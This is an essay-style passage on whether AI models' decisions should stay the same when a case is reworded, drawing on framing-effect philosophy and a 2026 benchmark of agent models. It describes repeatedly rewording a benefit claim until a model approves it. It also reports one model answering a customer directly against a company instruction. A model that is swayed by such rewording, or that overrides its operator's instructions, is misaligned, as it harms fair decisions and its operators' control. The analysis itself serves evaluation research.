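A more practical argument is that others can exploit a decision-maker whose choices depend on wording. Suppose a model manages a fund with $600,000 at risk. It chooses a safe plan over a gamble when a broker says the safe plan keeps $200,000, but chooses the gamble when the broker says the safe plan loses $400,000. It will also pay $100 to switch to the plan it chooses. The model starts with the safe plan. The broker describes the amount lost, and the model pays to switch to the gamble. The broker then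 describes the amount kept, and the model pays to switch back. It ends up with its original plan and $200 less, and the broker can repeat the process.

Framing experiments don't show that models would pay to switch. A person would probably notice the trick after a round or two, but a model that starts each conversation without any memory of the last one might not.

A more likely form of exploitation is to keep rewording a request until it succeeds. Suppose an agency uses a model to assess benefit claims, and the model approves an ineligible claim under one wording in ten. If the errors are independent, someone who submits ten differently worded versions has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one approval. Invariance would not be enough to prevent this, because a model unaffected by wording could still approve the claim at random in 10% of runs. Submitting the identical text ten times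 would then work equally well. The agency would also need to make the model's decisions less random or keep a record of earlier claims.

Fairness is another reason for framing invariance. Two people with the same income and the same rent should receive the same housing benefit, even if only one writes fluently or has a lawyer who knows which phrases work. In its replies, the model could use simpler words for one applicant, but it should tell both about their right to appeal.

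### Does consistency make tests more informative?

If a model's verdict depends on wording, a test with one wording may be a poor guide to what the model will do with another. Oh and Demberg concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld, because changes as small as new option labels altered the answers.

A central argument for invariance in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) is that people who disagree about which values a model should have still need it to follow a *coherent policy*. Such a policy gives the same verdict when the morally relevant features stay the same and responds when they change. The paper calls this a floor for alignment because it leaves open which values the policy should express.

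They tested nine models as agents in three scenarios. The agent has to decide whether to intervene in a chemical spill before a legal review, whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, or whether to answer a question about a company's data policy directly or just provide a link. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and raised the stakes in five steps. They also wrote versions in which everyone involved agreed on the right option.

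Each model's score for a scenario, which can be at most 1, combines four properties: stability across paraphrases, movement in one direction as the stakes rise, decisiveness, and choosing the option that everyone prefers. The table shows four of the models. The last column gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between two paraphrases at the same level of stakes.

| Model | Chemical spill | Data policy | Upgrade | Largest gap |
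|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |

A gap of 99 points means a model almost always took an action under one paraphrase and almost never under another. Gaps this large are worst cases chosen from many comparisons, so they don't show the effect of a typical change of wording. But each paraphrase was run 100 times, so chance can't explain them.

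A model's consistency in one scenario is also weak evidence that it will be consistent in another. Gemini scored 0.99 on the chemical spill but 0.21 on the data policy. An invariance test can still reveal that a single result is unreliable.

The decisiveness measure is harder to interpret. If a model takes an action in a share p of runs, its decisiveness is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50%. Libert and colleagues average p over the five paraphrases before applying this formula. If a model always acts under two paraphrases and never under the other three, the average is 40% and its decisiveness is only 0.04, even though it responds to each prompt the same way every time. A low score may therefore come from sensitivity to wording rather than from randomness in the model's response to a given prompt.

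A high score doesn't mean that the model chose correctly either. In the data policy scenario, Claude nearly always answered directly, while Kimi usually followed the company's instruction to hold back, and the two received almost the same score. Claude also showed over-invariance, sometimes answering directly even after learning that its internal documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online. Across the versions of this scenario with an agreed answer, Claude chose correctly about 72% of the time, but its overall score was 0.81.

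Libert and colleagues warn that training models to raise the score could make them follow rules rigidly. They recommend using the score to evaluate models but not to reward them in training.

### Agamemnon's choice

Bermúdez rejects extensionality as a general requirement, both in the 2022 paper and in his book *Frame It Again* (2020). His main example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but there is no wind. A prophet blames the goddess Artemis, and the only solution is for Agamemnon to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to her. On Bermúdez's reading, he has two preferences:

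- He prefers *following Artemis's will* to *failing his ships and people*.
- He prefers *failing his ships and people* to *murdering his daughter*.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter Iphigenia are the same act under two frames. Yet he prefers following Artemis's will to abandoning the expedition, and abandoning the expedition to murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. Someone with ordinary cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever they have, they would rather have another. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon avoids this circle because people have preferences about outcomes *as framed*, not about the outcomes alone.

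Bermúdez argues that quasi-cyclical preferences can be rational because some situations involve several important values, and each frame draws attention to different reasons. A careful decision-maker should respond to all of those reasons, and if this rational process leads to quasi-cyclical preferences, the preferences are rational too. He distinguishes this from the disease problem, where people typically don't notice that the two versions are equivalent.

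Choosing a frame deliberately can also be useful. Bermúdez cites a 1975 experiment in which children could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited. Children told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as little logs waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those who thought about how the treats tasted.

Several critics accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that he has quasi-cyclical preferences. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, compares him to someone who prefers coffee to tea but chooses tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. The preference for coffee holds only if all else is equal. Agamemnon can likewise prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still decide to sacrifice her in this case. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly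 argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences about whole outcomes with preferences about aspects of them.

Fisher (2022) argues in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* that it is hard to justify treating Agamemnon's preferences as being only about framed outcomes, because he knows that both frames describe the same outcome. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, raises the more basic question of whether the frames in experiments are equivalent. If they aren't, different responses to them don't show whether people are rational.

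Bermúdez replies that people can't always combine their reasons into one overall preference, because some reasons lose their force outside the frame in which they arose. Dohrn (2024) quotes this reply in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* but finds it insufficient, because even if some reasons influence people only within a frame, it doesn't follow that their final preferences must depend on the frame too.

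Dohrn's main objection concerns action. In his example, Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* can give himself up to save a man facing punishment in his place, or stay free and continue to support a town that depends on him. Valjean spends a night looking at the choice in different ways, which is a reasonable response to a hard problem, but eventually he has to act. If he still has quasi-cyclical preferences, then whatever he does, there is a frame in which he prefers the alternative. Bermúdez finds the same defect in cyclical preferences. If Valjean follows whichever frame is uppermost in his mind, his decision may depend on chance.

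Dohrn's distinction between deliberating well and deciding well seems right, and it makes Bermúdez's argument a weaker objection to invariance. In a typical framing experiment, a model sees only one description in each conversation. This is like asking one Agamemnon about obeying a goddess and another about murdering a daughter. Bermúdez's argument doesn't justify different verdicts from the two Agamemnons, because it is about a reasoner who knows both frames.

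A model that followed Bermúdez's example would look for the frame the user left out. DeFrame does something similar when it rewrites each question with the opposite wording. The model would then have much the same considerations available whichever description it received, so paying more attention to frames while deliberating could make its verdict depend less on the prompt.

### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

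The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, the moral judgments people make without inferring them from other beliefs. Wording and the order of stories have no bearing on whether a moral judgment is true. If they change someone's judgment of the same act, at least one of the conflicting judgments must be wrong. People usually can't tell which of their intuitions are affected, so an intuition can't justify a belief without independent confirmation.

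Demaree-Cotton replied that the effects are too small to support this conclusion. If a change of frame alters about 20% of judgments, it leaves about 80% unchanged, which doesn't look like general unreliability.

Suppose a yes-or-no moral question has a correct answer, and a person or model answers it under two wordings. If the answers differ, exactly one is wrong. The average error rate across both wordings is therefore at least half the flip rate, so a 20% flip rate means that at least 10% of answers are wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because both answers may be wrong when they agree. Demaree-Cotton is right that a 20% flip rate doesn't prove that intuitions are generally unreliable, but it can't show that they are reliable either.

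A 10% error rate might be tolerable in casual advice about a quarrel, but not in deciding who gets an organ transplant. Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation is easier to meet with a model than with a person, because a person may remember their first answer. A hospital could give the model several descriptions of the same case in separate conversations and refer any disagreement to a doctor. Agreement would make it less likely that the verdict depended on the wording, though it wouldn't prove that the verdict was right.

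### Should models copy people's framing effects?

Lior and colleagues found that models respond to reframed reviews much as people do. They ask whether developers should preserve such human tendencies or reduce them for fairness and consistency. The answer depends on whether the model is predicting people's choices or making its own.

If a public health agency asks how people will react to a leaflet about deaths, the model should predict the framing effect, because the leaflet's wording is one of the facts of the situation. If the agency asks which of two programs it should adopt, people's reaction to the word "die" is not in itself a reason to prefer either one. The model can predict how framing affects people without changing its own recommendation when the framing changes.

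A model trained to copy the overall pattern of human answers also wouldn't learn to distinguish sensible inferences about the speaker from mere reactions to the wording.

Many tests of moral judgment may reward models for copying people's framing effects. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities that researchers often confuse: predicting how a population would judge a case, and reaching a judgment by correctly applying a moral theory's principles to the relevant features. A model can have either ability without the other. If a benchmark gives points for matching people's answers, a model that shares their framing effects may score higher than one that applies the principles consistently.

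In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities draw a related distinction between moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, they want researchers to repeat each scenario with different wording and prompt formats, and to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it is part of planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

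Invariance is therefore only part of what Haas and colleagues ask for. A model that condemned every lie would pass the Monday test but fail the surprise party test. Even a model that passed both might give poor reasons for its verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for assessing whether moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent instead of whether the verdict matches an answer key.

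### A benefits assessor and a personal adviser

How much invariance to require also depends on the model's job. A benefits assessor applies public rules to everyone, while a personal adviser helps one person decide what to do with their own life.

| | Benefits assessor | Personal adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | The same for every description of the claim | The same, plus anything the wording reveals about the user |
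| **Verdict** | The same whenever the relevant facts are the same | The same unless the wording reveals a relevant aim or worry |
| **Reply** | The same reasons and information about appeals, in language the applicant understands | Free to vary in tone, order and detail |

Suppose the rules grant a payment to anyone who earns less than $2,000 a month and cares for a child. One applicant writes "I'm drowning and my little girl needs me", and another writes "I have one dependent". If both earn $1,900, both should receive the payment. If the first earns $2,100, she should not, however moving her letter is. Real letters may mix the figures in with other details, which makes the r ​ules harder to apply. Kilov and colleagues criticize existing research for relying too much on scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features.

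The wording can be evidence about what matters to the user. The woman who writes about "putting Dad in a home" may believe she has promised to look after him herself. If so, her situation differs from the other woman's, and the best advice may differ too. But the phrase is only weak evidence, because she may just be using a common expression. The adviser should ask her about it before changing its recommendation.

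An adviser that accepts the user's frame too readily can also help them deceive themselves. Crockett and Paul (2022) point out that in self-serving choices, reasoning within a frame can be rational from a first-person perspective but irrational from a third-person one. For example, someone who calls reading a partner's messages "making sure we're honest with each other" may find it reasonable, while an outsider sees an invasion of privacy. A good adviser would understand the user's description but also mention how the partner might describe the act.

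### Who decides what is relevant?

These cases suggest a more limited goal. Let E(d) be everything relevant to the decision that a careful reader would learn from a description d, including anything the choice of words reveals, and let V(d) be the model's verdict. Then:

if E(d) = E(d′), then V(d) = V(d′).

The verdict should also change when a change in the facts warrants a different decision. When a description emphasizes one consideration, the model should look for others before deciding. The reply can vary as long as it doesn't mislead anyone or leave out information they need.

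This version allows for information leakage and doesn't require a uniform tone, but someone still has to decide what counts as relevant. Kierans and colleagues note that there is no general method for identifying the morally relevant features of a new situation, so tests can cover only the features their designers thought of. If developers train a model to ignore all other features, they build their own moral views into it, even though the training appears to be only about consistency.

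Libert and colleagues say that the conditions in their tests require no particular moral theory, but judging whether a paraphrase preserves "every morally relevant feature" requires a view of which features are morally relevant. They also say that the names of an agent's software tools shouldn't affect its verdict, but a tool's name is often evidence of what it does. An agent that runs a tool called "simulate release" more readily than one called "release chemical" may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the names.

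Disagreement between moral theories makes this harder, and Haas and colleagues add that moral norms vary between cultures. They suggest that an international effort may be needed to develop culturally specific tests. The same pair of stories could then test for invariance in one culture and sensitivity in another.

Developers can reduce the problem by training for invariance only to changes that every serious moral view treats as irrelevant, and by publishing a list of these changes so others can challenge it. For a benefits assessor, the law already determines much of the list. A personal adviser has no such authority to rely on, and people often ask for advice because they don't know which facts should matter most.
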